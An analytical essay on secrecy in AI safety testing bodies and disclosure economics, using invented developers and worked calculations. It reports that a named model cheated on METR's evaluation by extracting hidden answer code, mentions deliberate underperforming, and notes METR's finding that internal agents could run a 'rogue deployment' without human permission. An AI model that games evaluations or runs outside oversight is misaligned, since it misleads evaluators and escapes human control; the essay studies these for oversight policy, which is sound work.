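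The list of attendees came from people familiar with that meeting, not from the White House. It included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with "a variety of smaller companies" that Forlini does not name. Attending a meeting about a voluntary review does not commit a company to anything, so the companies listed are only possible participants.

Outsiders know more about some of the reviews that came before the framework. In June the government used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with Anthropic on their security. It also worked with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. In each case, the review drew attention because customers were waiting for the product. If a company submitted a model and then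 quietly abandoned it, the public might never hear about the model or the review, because there would be no launch to prompt questions.

The secrecy of the eligibility rules matters as much as the secrecy of the participants. Suppose Corvane, the invented developer with weak safeguards, releases a powerful model without submitting it. If the rules were public, a journalist could check whether the model qualified and ask Corvane why it had skipped the review. If the rules are secret, Corvane can say the model wasn't eligible, and nobody outside the select group can contradict it. Outsiders also find it almost impossible to count refusals, because they don't know which developers had eligible models.

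Forlini found no clear reason for the decision. National security is one possible reason, since a detailed description of how the government tests for weapons knowledge could be dangerous. Preventing developers from training on the tests is a weak justification, because the White House showed the framework to developers and withheld it from everyone else. Neither reason seems to justify withholding the eligibility rules or the deadlines, which the White House could publish without revealing any tests.

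Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to the combination of "secret, voluntary rules". He has a point, because companies that stay out of a public scheme have to explain themselves, and the government can force companies to comply with a mandatory one. The White House framework is neither public nor mandatory, so it relies on the companies' goodwill and on what officials can persuade them to do in private.

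The eligibility requirements and review process were still unpublished in mid-September, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration nevertheless declined to produce key documents in a letter from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

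### Public members, private exchange

The Frontier Model Forum publicly names its member firms but keeps what they tell each other confidential. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it and have been members since.

A member that discovers a jailbreak can share the technique and the material needed to reproduce it, so that other members can test it on their own models. Members can also warn each other about data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data, or share technical signs that identify a group trying to break in. The Forum provides the legal and technical arrangements for sharing this information confidentially while protecting intellectual property and complying with antitrust law.

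According to the Frontier Model Forum, members have used the system to exchange collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used it to write guidance about dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. For example, either a vaccine developer or someone planning to release a virus might ask how it spreads. The guidance covers cyber and biological risks and comes with datasets for evaluating models.

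Confidentiality is easy to justify for most of this material, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on a rival's. But the Forum's progress update also left out the number of warnings members had exchanged, which wouldn't help an attacker, and the names of the firms that had supplied them. Outsiders know which firms can share information through the Forum but can't tell which of them do.

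The Forum's planned pilot with non-members, which would start with "other frontier AI companies", could also make participants harder to identify. Until now, the membership list has roughly shown which firms have access to the exchange. Once outside companies join, that list will leave them out, and the Forum hasn't said whether it will name them elsewhere. If it doesn't, Corvane could receive the members' warnings and contribute its own without appearing on any public list. The members would know it was taking part, but its customers would have no reason to ask whether it was.

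Governments that use the Forum's planned channels would presumably learn more about the threats than the public does, as would the people in the wider safety field the Forum wants to share sensitive tools with. They may or may not also learn which company reported a threat, and that could affect what companies are willing to report.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a new body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The idea came from a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who proposed that the United States set up an organisation to test advanced models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. Hassabis wanted the government to oversee the organisation, the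 industry to fund it, and independent experts and representatives of open-source AI to staff it. According to Scripps News, the essay prompted the three companies to begin talks, which remained private until September.

By then the plan had changed, and the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The White House had told them to reach consensus within the industry before the government got involved. Some company representatives still hoped for a relationship with the government later.

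According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, SAFA would write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, decide how AI companies' voluntary safety promises should work in practice, set the qualifications for independent auditors, and support outside organisations that test models before release. The article also reports that the working group disagreed about whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought that CAISI lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and wanted SAFA to run additional evaluations.

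The outcome of that disagreement will affect how much SAFA has to keep secret. A body that writes standards can do most of its work in the open. If it also tests models, it will need to decide whether to publish each company's results, and if it receives incident reports, whether to name the company that sent them. Press accounts of the plan don't describe rules for either decision or what powers SAFA would have to enforce its standards.

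The membership rules were unsettled in September, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The planners expected the first round of evaluations to exclude Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. SAFA's standards might still apply later to any of their models that reached the threshold. A developer left out of the first round could presumably still belong to SAFA and help write the standards before SAFA tested any of its models.

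The public explanation for Meta's absence is that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks individual companies should be responsible for the safety of their own products (ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). Politico reported that he had also advised Trump against a standards body in a phone call that summer.

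Other developers worry about being left out. Two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needed guardrails but said the dispute was over who wrote them and "who gets to participate", according to The Straits Times. 李 reports similar fears in the industry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-model developers.

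Publishing a membership list would answer only part of this complaint. Cohere could see who belonged, but it would also need to know how members voted and who chose the benchmarks. If the three founders set the threshold that defines a frontier model, they will have a lot of influence over which of their competitors SAFA tests. They could set it high enough to exempt smaller companies, or low enough to make them pay for evaluations they can barely afford.

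The choice of advisers could also create conflicts of interest. The working group has considered Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. 李 cautions that the planners hadn't formally approached everyone on their lists. If both accepted, SAFA would have one adviser whose organisation depends on access to the founders' models and another with ties to a founder and to the government's testing centre. Such conflicts might be hard to avoid in a field with so few experts, but readers of SAFA's reports would want to know about them.

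All these details come from unnamed sources, and Stan noted that The Next Web had not verified them. As of December the companies were still within the launch window they had reportedly set, so the lack of published membership rules in the September accounts is not evidence that they intend to conceal who takes part.

### Named developers, unnamed testers

The developer's name can also be public while the tester's is hidden. This matters now because of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump published on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it.

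Under the accord, companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should oversee the reports from both. The one-page accord is public, unlike the August framework. But as The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, it doesn't identify the auditors or set detailed technical standards for what they must test, and it isn't legally binding.

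The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. SAFA would do some of the same work, but without Meta. Meta agreed to the meetings and to outside audits despite Zuckerberg's opposition to a joint standards body.

In December the administration met the signatories again to set dates, and the White House's list had SpaceX in place of xAI. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and said they would aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The reported commitments don't include naming the auditors.

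A company could therefore satisfy the accord by announcing that "independent experts" had checked its controls. Readers couldn't find out whether the experts knew the subject, how much the company had paid them, or whether they also sold it other services. They also wouldn't notice if the company replaced a critical auditor with a more agreeable one. Anthropic at least named METR and SecureBio, so people who doubt either organisation can look at its funding and past work.

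An unnamed auditor also has less reason to be careful. If METR says that a company's risk report is sound and the report turns out to be badly wrong, METR's reputation suffers. An anonymous auditor can make the same mistake and still be hired by a company that doesn't know about it. Some testers, such as biologists who don't want attention from people looking for dangerous knowledge, have good reasons to stay anonymous. But this applies mostly to individual staff, and a company could usually protect them while still naming the organisation they work for.

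The table sets out what was public about each body or scheme.

| Body or scheme | Who takes part | Models and results | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Some companies, through public promises and announcements | Some models by name, others only as colours or in pooled figures | Microsoft announced an agreement in 2026, but press coverage gave few terms |
| CAISI | Five companies with announced agreements | A total of more than 40 evaluations, with no models named in NIST's announcement | A general description of the agreements |
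| White House framework | Several companies that attended a meeting, named by unnamed sources | Some earlier reviews, mostly known because of product launches | Withheld |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member firms, with the naming of outside companies undecided or undisclosed | Types of information exchanged | Categories of information, but not the full agreement |
| SAFA | Three founders, with membership undecided in September | Still only a plan in the September accounts | Undecided in September |
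| White House accord | Six signatories, but not their auditors | No requirement to publish in the reported terms | The full one-page text |

### Is any developer a secret member?

None of these announcements and press reports identifies a frontier developer as a secret member of any of these bodies. This is only weak evidence that there are no such members, since a developer that had kept its membership secret wouldn't appear in these sources.

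The closest confirmed case is the private talks about SAFA, which the three companies kept quiet for about two months at most, between Hassabis's essay in July and the first press report in September. Journalists follow all three closely, and many people at each company probably had to know. A less prominent developer might find secrecy easier. Forlini's sources named five of the companies that went to the White House on 4 August, all already famous.

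## Why would a developer join in secret, and which developers does secrecy attract?

Developers have been fairly open about why they keep evidence out of published reports, but have said much less about why one might hide that it takes part at all. Their statements and contracts document some likely motives, but others are guesses about what a sensible company would fear. The documented motives are mostly reasons to hide information, which a developer can often do even when the report names it.

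### Secrets that rivals could use

The best documented fear is that evaluators will take trade secrets to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* attributed this worry to both Anthropic and OpenAI. One of its sources said the worry is hard to settle because the information a company most wants to protect can also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. For example, a training method might make a model much cheaper to run but also make its written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Both rivals and anyone trying to monitor the model would want to know about that method.

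OpenAI has published parts of its contracts with outside testers. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers must keep confidential the terms of the agreement, the work they produce for OpenAI, and whatever they learn about its business. They can publish research only after OpenAI approves it in writing. OpenAI says it reviews these publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

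The contracts are especially strict about unreleased models. Anything a tester produces by using one is confidential, and a model counts as unreleased if the general public still can't use it when the tester wants to publish. A tester who finds a serious flaw in an early version may therefore need OpenAI's permission to describe it even after a later version is released. Under one of the excerpted contracts, most restrictions lapse after two years, except those on trade secrets, but by then OpenAI would probably have replaced the model.

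Developers have good reason to be careful with early versions of their models. OpenAI gives some testers models with fewer safeguards so that the testers can find out what the models can do. It also gives some testers direct access to a model's written reasoning, which can reveal that the model is underperforming on purpose. Either kind of access would be useful to an attacker or a rival.

A developer may have good reason to hide that it is having an unreleased model tested. METR (2026) described a confidentiality policy that covers the timing of its evaluations as well as the developer's identity. If rivals learned that Corvane, the invented developer with weak safeguards, had just sent METR a new model, they could guess that a launch was near and bring forward their own. This reason for secrecy ends once the model is on sale, so it justifies a few weeks of silence but not permanent anonymity.

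### A roadmap for going faster

Another documented motive is concern that the evidence might give others a roadmap for speeding up too. McCandlish gave this reason for Anthropic's redactions in November, ETV Bharat reported.

This argument depends on the evidence being specific enough to copy. Anthropic let METR publish that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which is of little use to other developers. A list of the research tasks Anthropic had automated, with the time each one saved, could help them a lot.

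If the argument is right, it poses a problem for industry groups, because their members are the other frontier developers, the companies best able to follow a roadmap. A developer with this worry should be happier to show its evidence to METR, which doesn't build frontier models, than to such a group. It might still join the group but share only warnings about attacks.

The worry also applies mainly to developers that are ahead, because a company that is behind has no roadmap worth copying. So this motive for secrecy has little to do with having bad safety results.

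### Bad results with a name on them

A developer would understandably not want its name on a bad result. No company has given this as its reason for secrecy in the statements and contracts described here, which isn't surprising, since saying so would invite the suspicion it wanted to avoid.

In June, METR (2026) published a result of this kind about GPT-5.6 Sol, a named OpenAI model. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model kept cheating, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted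 them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

METR evaluated the model under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone in response to OpenAI's review. The model went on sale on 9 July, less than two weeks after the post appeared, so the embarrassment doesn't seem to have harmed OpenAI much.

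This bad result was fairly mild, though. METR also concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and it found the cheating reassuring in one way, because OpenAI had caught and shared similar misbehaviour itself. A company would presumably be hurt much more if an evaluator judged its model too dangerous to release.

Evaluators behave as if the fear is real. METR and Redwood Research admitted that worry about deterring developers had influenced how they wrote their report on the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for deception, also limit what OpenAI can keep out of Apollo's reports. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted by the commentator Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply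 because a finding is unfavourable. That restriction suggests that whoever agreed the terms thought a developer might try to remove unfavourable findings.

### Lawsuits and politics

A developer might also fear that someone will use a test result against it in court. If an agent damages a customer's systems, the customer's lawyers would want to show that an evaluator had warned the developer about that behaviour. There is little evidence that this fear influences developers. METR's staff at Anthropic can't see legally privileged information, according to Reuters, but most companies would keep that from an outsider. According to OpenAI's contract excerpts, a tester can hand over confidential material under a court order if it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. Such clauses are also common, so this one is only weak evidence that OpenAI was worried about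 lawsuits.

A company could equally want to show a court that it had invited experts to look for problems and fixed what they found. Whether testing helps or hurts in a lawsuit would depend on what the company did afterwards.

Fear of political attack is another plausible motive. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, May 2025) reported that White House officials were annoyed with Anthropic for lobbying against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, for hiring former Biden officials, and for its chief executive's prediction that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. None of these objections concerned testing, but a developer that saw how Anthropic was treated could reasonably worry that joining a safety body would make it look politically aligned with Anthropic.

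By September 2026, President Trump was dismissing warnings about AI risk as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times, and Nvidia's chief executive called such predictions irresponsible. Two weeks later, Trump signed an accord in which six companies, including Nvidia, agreed to outside audits. A company that avoided testing bodies in early September to please the White House would no longer have had that reason by the end of the month.

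Secrecy can also make a political attack worse. Hidden membership would make Cohere's accusation of a cartel easier to believe and raise antitrust questions. Developers worried about attacks from smaller rivals would probably do better to join openly.

### The fear of being held to it

Once a company has publicly given evaluators access, people may expect it to do so every time, on terms at least as good. OpenAI's experience in the autumn of 2026 illustrates this risk, although OpenAI hasn't said it regrets anything.

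In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo would have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had done this voluntarily and with credible partners, but thought it didn't meet Altman's commitment and looked like a retreat from it.

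Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher, objecting that the evaluators had limited access and that in many cases OpenAI would approve their team members and choose which staff they could talk to. It also noted that OpenAI had admitted METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent company has sued OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but the restrictions it listed came largely from the announcements.

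The critics could judge OpenAI against Altman's pledge because he had made it in public. Another developer might decide to start quietly and see how the first assessment goes. METR seemed somewhat sympathetic to this approach in June, when it wrote that it supported trying out evaluation arrangements without the "additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship".

OpenAI drew this criticism before the evaluators had found anything. Being named can therefore hurt a developer even if its results turn out good, at least if people think it has offered less than it promised.

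### What a developer gains by being named

Developers also have reasons to take part openly, and most known cases suggest that these usually outweigh the reasons for secrecy. OpenAI says it wants outside testing to build trust in its safeguards, and it often summarizes the results in its system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's capabilities and risks. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), which covers companies' safety practices, OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. A company that kept its testing secret would have had to give a vague answer.

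Regulators and politicians give developers another reason to participate openly. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling commitments it had made under the White House accord, which it could hardly have done without naming the evaluators. Reuters reported that AI companies have also promoted outside evaluation as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing down. Companies can only use that argument against stricter rules if lawmakers know about the evaluations.

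It is less clear how much investors, customers and staff care. Anthropic invited METR to examine its data the same year it prepared to sell shares to the public, and might have expected investors to approve. But McCandlish said the company began the work because it expected progress to keep accelerating, and he didn't mention investors. Customers can use only results they can match to a product, so they have some reason to prefer named developers, but it isn't established that they pay or buy more as a result.

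Two researchers publicly warned about the dangers of AI in September after resigning from major developers, which suggests that some staff care deeply about safety. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had just left Anthropic, which was already working openly with METR, so visible testing evidently isn't enough to keep everyone.

### Working out who joins

A simple calculation shows how these motives could combine. Let b be the private benefit of joining, such as finding a weakness before customers do, and let c be the cost, including staff time, computing power and legal work. OpenAI got this kind of benefit when it released its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify. Outside assessors reviewed its method for estimating how dangerous someone could make the models by retraining them, and OpenAI changed the method in response.

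Let r be the reward for being named, L the loss if a bad result becomes tied to the company's name, and p the chance of that happening to a named participant. On average, a company that joins under its own name gets

b + r − c − pL

and it joins if this is above zero. A company that joins confidentially gives up r but faces a smaller chance, q, that a bad result becomes tied to its name. It gets

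b − c − qL.

Suppose b is 4, c is 3, r is 2, L is 20 and q is 0.02. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Pellam, another invented company, has good safeguards and a p of 0.05, while Corvane has a p of 0.30.

If Pellam joins openly, it gets 4 + 2 − 3 − (0.05 × 20) = 2.0. Corvane would get 4 + 2 − 3 − (0.30 × 20) = −3.0, so it stays out if the body names every member. Joining confidentially is worth 4 − 3 − (0.02 × 20) = 0.6 to either company. If the body offers confidentiality, Pellam still prefers to be named because 2.0 is more than 0.6, but Corvane now joins confidentially because 0.6 is more than the 0 it gets by staying out.

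This is an example of adverse selection, in which an offer attracts mainly the participants with the most to hide or the least to contribute. It usually harms whoever makes the offer. An insurer, for example, loses money if its customers are mostly people who expect to make claims. But a testing body should want Corvane as a member, because Corvane is the company that most needs testing. The body gains from this only if Corvane acts on what it learns, rather than filing the report away and releasing the model unchanged.

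The confidential option also has a drawback, because it can hide companies that would otherwise have joined by name. When the body names everyone, any company with a p below 0.15 joins. When the body also offers confidentiality, only those with a p below 0.12 choose to be named. A company with a p of 0.13 would get 0.4 by joining openly and 0.6 by joining confidentially, so it chooses confidentiality. How much this matters depends on how many companies have a p between 0.12 and 0.15. With only a handful of frontier developers, there might be none.

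### Changing the numbers

The table shows what happens when one number changes and the others stay the same. The figures are each company's average gain.

| Change | Pellam, named | Corvane, named | Either company, confidential | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | −3.0 | 0.6 | Pellam openly, Corvane confidentially |
| Higher leak risk (q = 0.10) | 2.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | Only Pellam, openly |
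| No reward for being named (r = 0) | 0.0 | −5.0 | 0.6 | Both confidentially |
| Large reward for being named (r = 6) | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Both openly |
| Smaller loss from a bad result (L = 5) | 2.75 | 1.5 | 0.9 | Both openly |

Safer companies join openly and riskier ones join in secret only in the first row. If people stop rewarding visible participation, even Pellam joins in secret. If they reward it enough, perhaps because large customers insist on it, Corvane joins openly and the body doesn't need a confidential option.

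The last row may be closer to reality than the first, at least for the biggest developers. OpenAI let METR publish the cheating result and released the model soon afterwards, which is consistent with a small loss from that sort of finding. Only a much worse finding about a named developer would show whether the loss can be large.

The calculation gives both companies the same leak risk, q, but Corvane should have six times as many bad results as Pellam, so it has more to leak. Suppose instead that one in ten bad results leaks with the company's name attached. Pellam's q is then 0.005, and it gains 0.9 from joining confidentially. Corvane's q is 0.03, and it gains 0.4, so it still joins. But if one in five leaks, Corvane's q rises to 0.06 and it would lose 0.2 by joining, so it stays out.

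Corvane breaks even on joining in secret if the chance of a leak is one in six. Someone guessing at random among five companies would have a higher chance, one in five, of naming the right one. A guess does less damage than a leaked document, but Corvane might still not trust the body's offer of confidentiality.

This version also changes which companies secrecy attracts. Moderately risky companies join, but the riskiest stay out. At a leak rate of one in ten, a company with p above 0.5 doesn't join, because it expects so many bad results that even a small leak rate deters it.

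### Waiting for the results

So far, each company has had to decide whether to be named before the testing starts. But a developer with a right to approve publications may be able to see the results before deciding whether to put its name on them.

Suppose a company can join confidentially and reveal itself only if it does well, collecting the reward of 2 in that case. With q back at 0.02 for both companies, Pellam gets 4 − 3 + (0.95 × 2) − (0.02 × 20) = 2.5, which is better than the 2.0 it got by joining openly from the start. Corvane gets 4 − 3 + (0.70 × 2) − (0.02 × 20) = 2.0. Both companies now join confidentially, and both usually announce good results, though Corvane does so less often.

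Letting developers see their test results before choosing whether to stay confidential is better for them than either of the original options, but worse for the public than making them commit in advance. If a body offers a confidential option, safer companies will therefore participate publicly only if they have to choose before they know their results.

OpenAI's published contract terms come close to letting it release only flattering results about unreleased models, because testers need written approval to publish anything about them. The GPT-5.6 Sol report included a bad result and was still published, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't always block unflattering reports, even though it would have more to gain by doing so. But we can't tell from one published bad result how many others stayed private.

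### What the calculation omits

The calculation treats p as a measure of how risky a company is, but p also depends on how much the company lets evaluators see. OpenAI gave METR direct access to GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning and told it about internal incidents. A developer that gave METR only the access a customer gets and no incident reports would probably have had a better result from the same model. Secrecy could therefore attract unusually candid companies as well as unusually careless ones, and the body couldn't tell from the request for secrecy alone which kind it had.

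Companies also don't know their own p. If Corvane wrongly believes that its safeguards are as good as Pellam's, it will join openly and then do worse on the tests than it expected. This mistake is probably common with new kinds of test, and it could bring risky companies into a body that offers no secrecy.

A bad report also does more damage to a company that is about to sell shares than to one with patient private owners. Pellam could be safer than Corvane and still want more secrecy if it were planning a share sale that month. Anthropic was in roughly that position in November. It kept its name on METR's report but redacted most of the important evidence.

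The calculation also assumes that a company loses nothing by staying out. Suppose instead that customers and politicians impose a penalty of 4 on any developer that doesn't appear to take part. The public can't tell a confidential participant from an absentee, so Corvane would incur the penalty whether it stayed out or joined confidentially. It would get −4.0 by staying out, −3.4 by joining confidentially and −3.0 by joining openly, so it would join openly. Pressure on absentees therefore makes secret membership less attractive relative to open membership.

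Finally, a body can name its participants but report its findings about them as a group. In its pilot with four developers, METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. This conclusion was alarming, but it covered the whole group, so none of the four looked worse than the others. Each could still tell the public that it had taken part. A developer that fears comparison with its competitors more than criticism of the industry might accept these terms without asking for secrecy.

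### Has confidentiality brought anyone in?

No one has established that confidentiality has persuaded any frontier developer to join a testing body it would otherwise have avoided. To show this, a body would have to report how many developers it invited, how many refused under each set of terms, and whether any changed their minds when offered more secrecy. METR's report on its pilot names the four companies that took part but doesn't give the number METR approached. A company that joined only because it wouldn't be named would also be unlikely to say so.

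There is better evidence that confidentiality gives evaluators deeper access to companies that have already agreed to take part. OpenAI says it uses non-disclosure agreements so that it can share non-public information with testers, and METR agrees that it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details in confidence. A company seems very unlikely to hand over unreleased models without some promise of confidentiality. But these agreements protect what the evaluators see, and OpenAI has willingly named the evaluators who sign them.

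Visible participation also grew during 2026, even though developers weren't offered anonymity. Anthropic expanded METR's access in October, and OpenAI announced its four assessors in November. This suggests that the largest developers can accept being named if they keep some control over the details. It doesn't prove that secrecy is useless, because public pressure after that summer's security incidents may explain much of the growth.

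The best-known holdouts don't seem to want secrecy either. Meta's chief executive objects in principle to industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and a confidential seat would not address that objection. Cohere complained that the largest developers would write the rules without it, and wanted a larger public role. If secrecy attracts any developer, it is more likely to be a less prominent one whose reasons for staying out have not been reported.

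There is no direct test of whether confidential members are riskier than named ones. The testing body would be best placed to run one, by comparing the two groups' results. But if it had only two or three confidential members, it could hardly publish the comparison without revealing a lot about each of them.

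## Can the public trust results when participants may be hidden?

A testing body can compare its confidential members with its named ones, but the public usually can't. Readers have to judge the companies on the list and guess about any that are missing. This is especially hard when companies can leave without an announcement, because a company is more likely to leave after a bad result than after a good one.

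### A calculation about silent exits

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of developers would get a bad result if a body tested them, and that the body invites half of all developers at random. Each invited developer sees its result before deciding whether to stay, and leaves with probability 0.8 after a bad result and 0.1 after a good one.

Among invited developers, the share that get a bad result and leave is

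0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24

and the share that get a good result and leave is

0.70 × 0.1 = 0.07.

So 0.31 of invited developers leave. If the body announces exits, readers know which companies are in this group, and the chance that one of them had a bad result is

0.24 / 0.31 = 0.77, or about 77%.

The developers that stay include 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06 with bad results and 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63 with good ones, which makes 0.69 in total. The chance that a developer on the final list had a bad result is therefore

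0.06 / 0.69 = 0.09, or about 9%.

Now suppose that exits are silent and the invitation list is secret. A developer that isn't on the final list may have left, or the body may never have invited it. As shares of all developers, the unlisted ones are made up of

- uninvited and bad: 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15
- uninvited and good: 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35
- left after a bad result: 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12
- left after a good result: 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.035

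The bad ones add up to 0.27 and the whole group to 0.655, so the chance that an unlisted developer is bad is

0.27 / 0.655 = 0.41, or about 41%.

The table shows how likely a well-informed reader should think it is that each kind of developer is bad.

| Developer | Body announces exits | Exits are silent and invitations secret |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 9% | 9% |
| Left | 77% | 41% |
| Never invited | 30% | 41% |

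If the body doesn't disclose which companies left, it protects those companies but makes developers it never contacted look worse. An uninvited developer can say that it was never invited, but a company that left could falsely say the same. If the body won't confirm either claim, the honest company can't show that it is telling the truth.

The body could prevent this without announcing exits by publishing the invitation list at the start. Anyone could then compare that list with the final one, and the figure for a missing invitee would go back up to 77%. A silent exit therefore protects a company only if its invitation was also secret.

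The protection also depends on how many developers the body invites. If it invites 90% of them, the chance that an unlisted developer is bad rises to 0.246 / 0.379, or about 65%. If it invites 10%, the chance is about 32%, barely above the starting point. There are so few frontier developers that a body would probably invite most of them, so leaving silently would protect them less than it would a company in a large industry.

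But readers need to know why companies leave. If most exits come from contract disputes, and companies leave 30% of the time whatever their results, then a company that leaves is no more likely to have had bad results than one that stays. Outsiders don't have exit rates for AI testing bodies, so they can't tell how closely this example matches what happens.

Announcing exits also gives companies with good results a reason to put up with a tedious process, since leaving would make them look guilty. If such companies left only 2% of the time, the chance that a departing company had a bad result would rise from 77% to about 94%. Some companies that expect bad results would presumably refuse the invitation instead, and the body would learn nothing about them either.

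### Why silence should be bad news

Economists have argued that companies can't gain by hiding bad results, because readers will assume the worst. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated this with a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows how many are inside. The seller can't lie but may say nothing. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by saying "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should conclude that there are exactly six, so he does best to state the true number.

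Kevin Smith's notes for a Stanford course, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give an example with students' grades. Grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and at first only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. The others average 2.9, so anyone above that would rather reveal their grades than have people assume 2.9. Once they do, the rest average 2.45, and those above 2.45 want to reveal theirs too. This continues until everyone has disclosed. If the same thing happened with AI developers, Pellam would publish its good results, developers with moderately good results would follow, and eventually everyone would infer from Corvane's silence that its results were terrible.

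Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion using the example of a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. Buyers assume that he conceals only unfavourable data, so he reveals everything. Milgrom pointed out that this version depends on the extreme assumption that buyers can check a statement like "I have reported everything I know." A redaction statement lets readers check something similar for a single document, but readers of a membership list have no equivalent.

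Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This rule is useful for reading the system cards in which developers summarise outside tests. If a developer chose three tests out of ten, readers should assume that the other seven went no better than the worst of the three. The rule is less useful when the evaluator chose what to include, or when the tests measure things too different to rank.

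### Hiding among companies that have nothing to report

Companies can hide bad results if readers don't know which companies have results. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers would withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect their firm's future earnings. In one of his explanations, as Smith presents it, some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none. Managers with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for uninformed ones.

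This works even when most companies have been through testing. Suppose test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and one developer in five has never taken the test. Untested developers would have scored 50 on average. A tested developer publishes its score only if that is higher than the score T that readers attribute to a silent company. Readers know this, so T has to equal the average of the untested developers and the tested ones with scores below T:

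T = (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × T/100 × T/2) / (0.2 + 0.8 × T/100).

T is about 31. Every tested developer with a lower score stays silent, and readers treat it as if it had scored 31, although the average score in this group is about 15. If only one developer in twenty is untested, T falls to about 18. If readers know that everyone has taken the test, T is zero and the argument about apples holds again.

A secret invitation list leaves the public unsure whether a company that discloses nothing had anything to disclose. Redactions usually don't create this doubt. Readers of METR's November report on Anthropic, for example, knew that the company had removed evidence, so they couldn't mistake Anthropic for a company with nothing to disclose.

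The better excuse for a redaction is that publishing the evidence would be costly. Smith describes a model by Verrecchia (1983) in which a firm pays a fixed cost whenever it discloses. With the same even spread of scores and a cost equal to 10 points, firms with scores below 20 stay silent. If a firm with a score of 19 stays silent, readers treat it as a 10, but revealing its score would leave it with only 9. Readers who believe the cost is real should therefore be less alarmed by silence, though they should still expect a silent firm to be worse than average.

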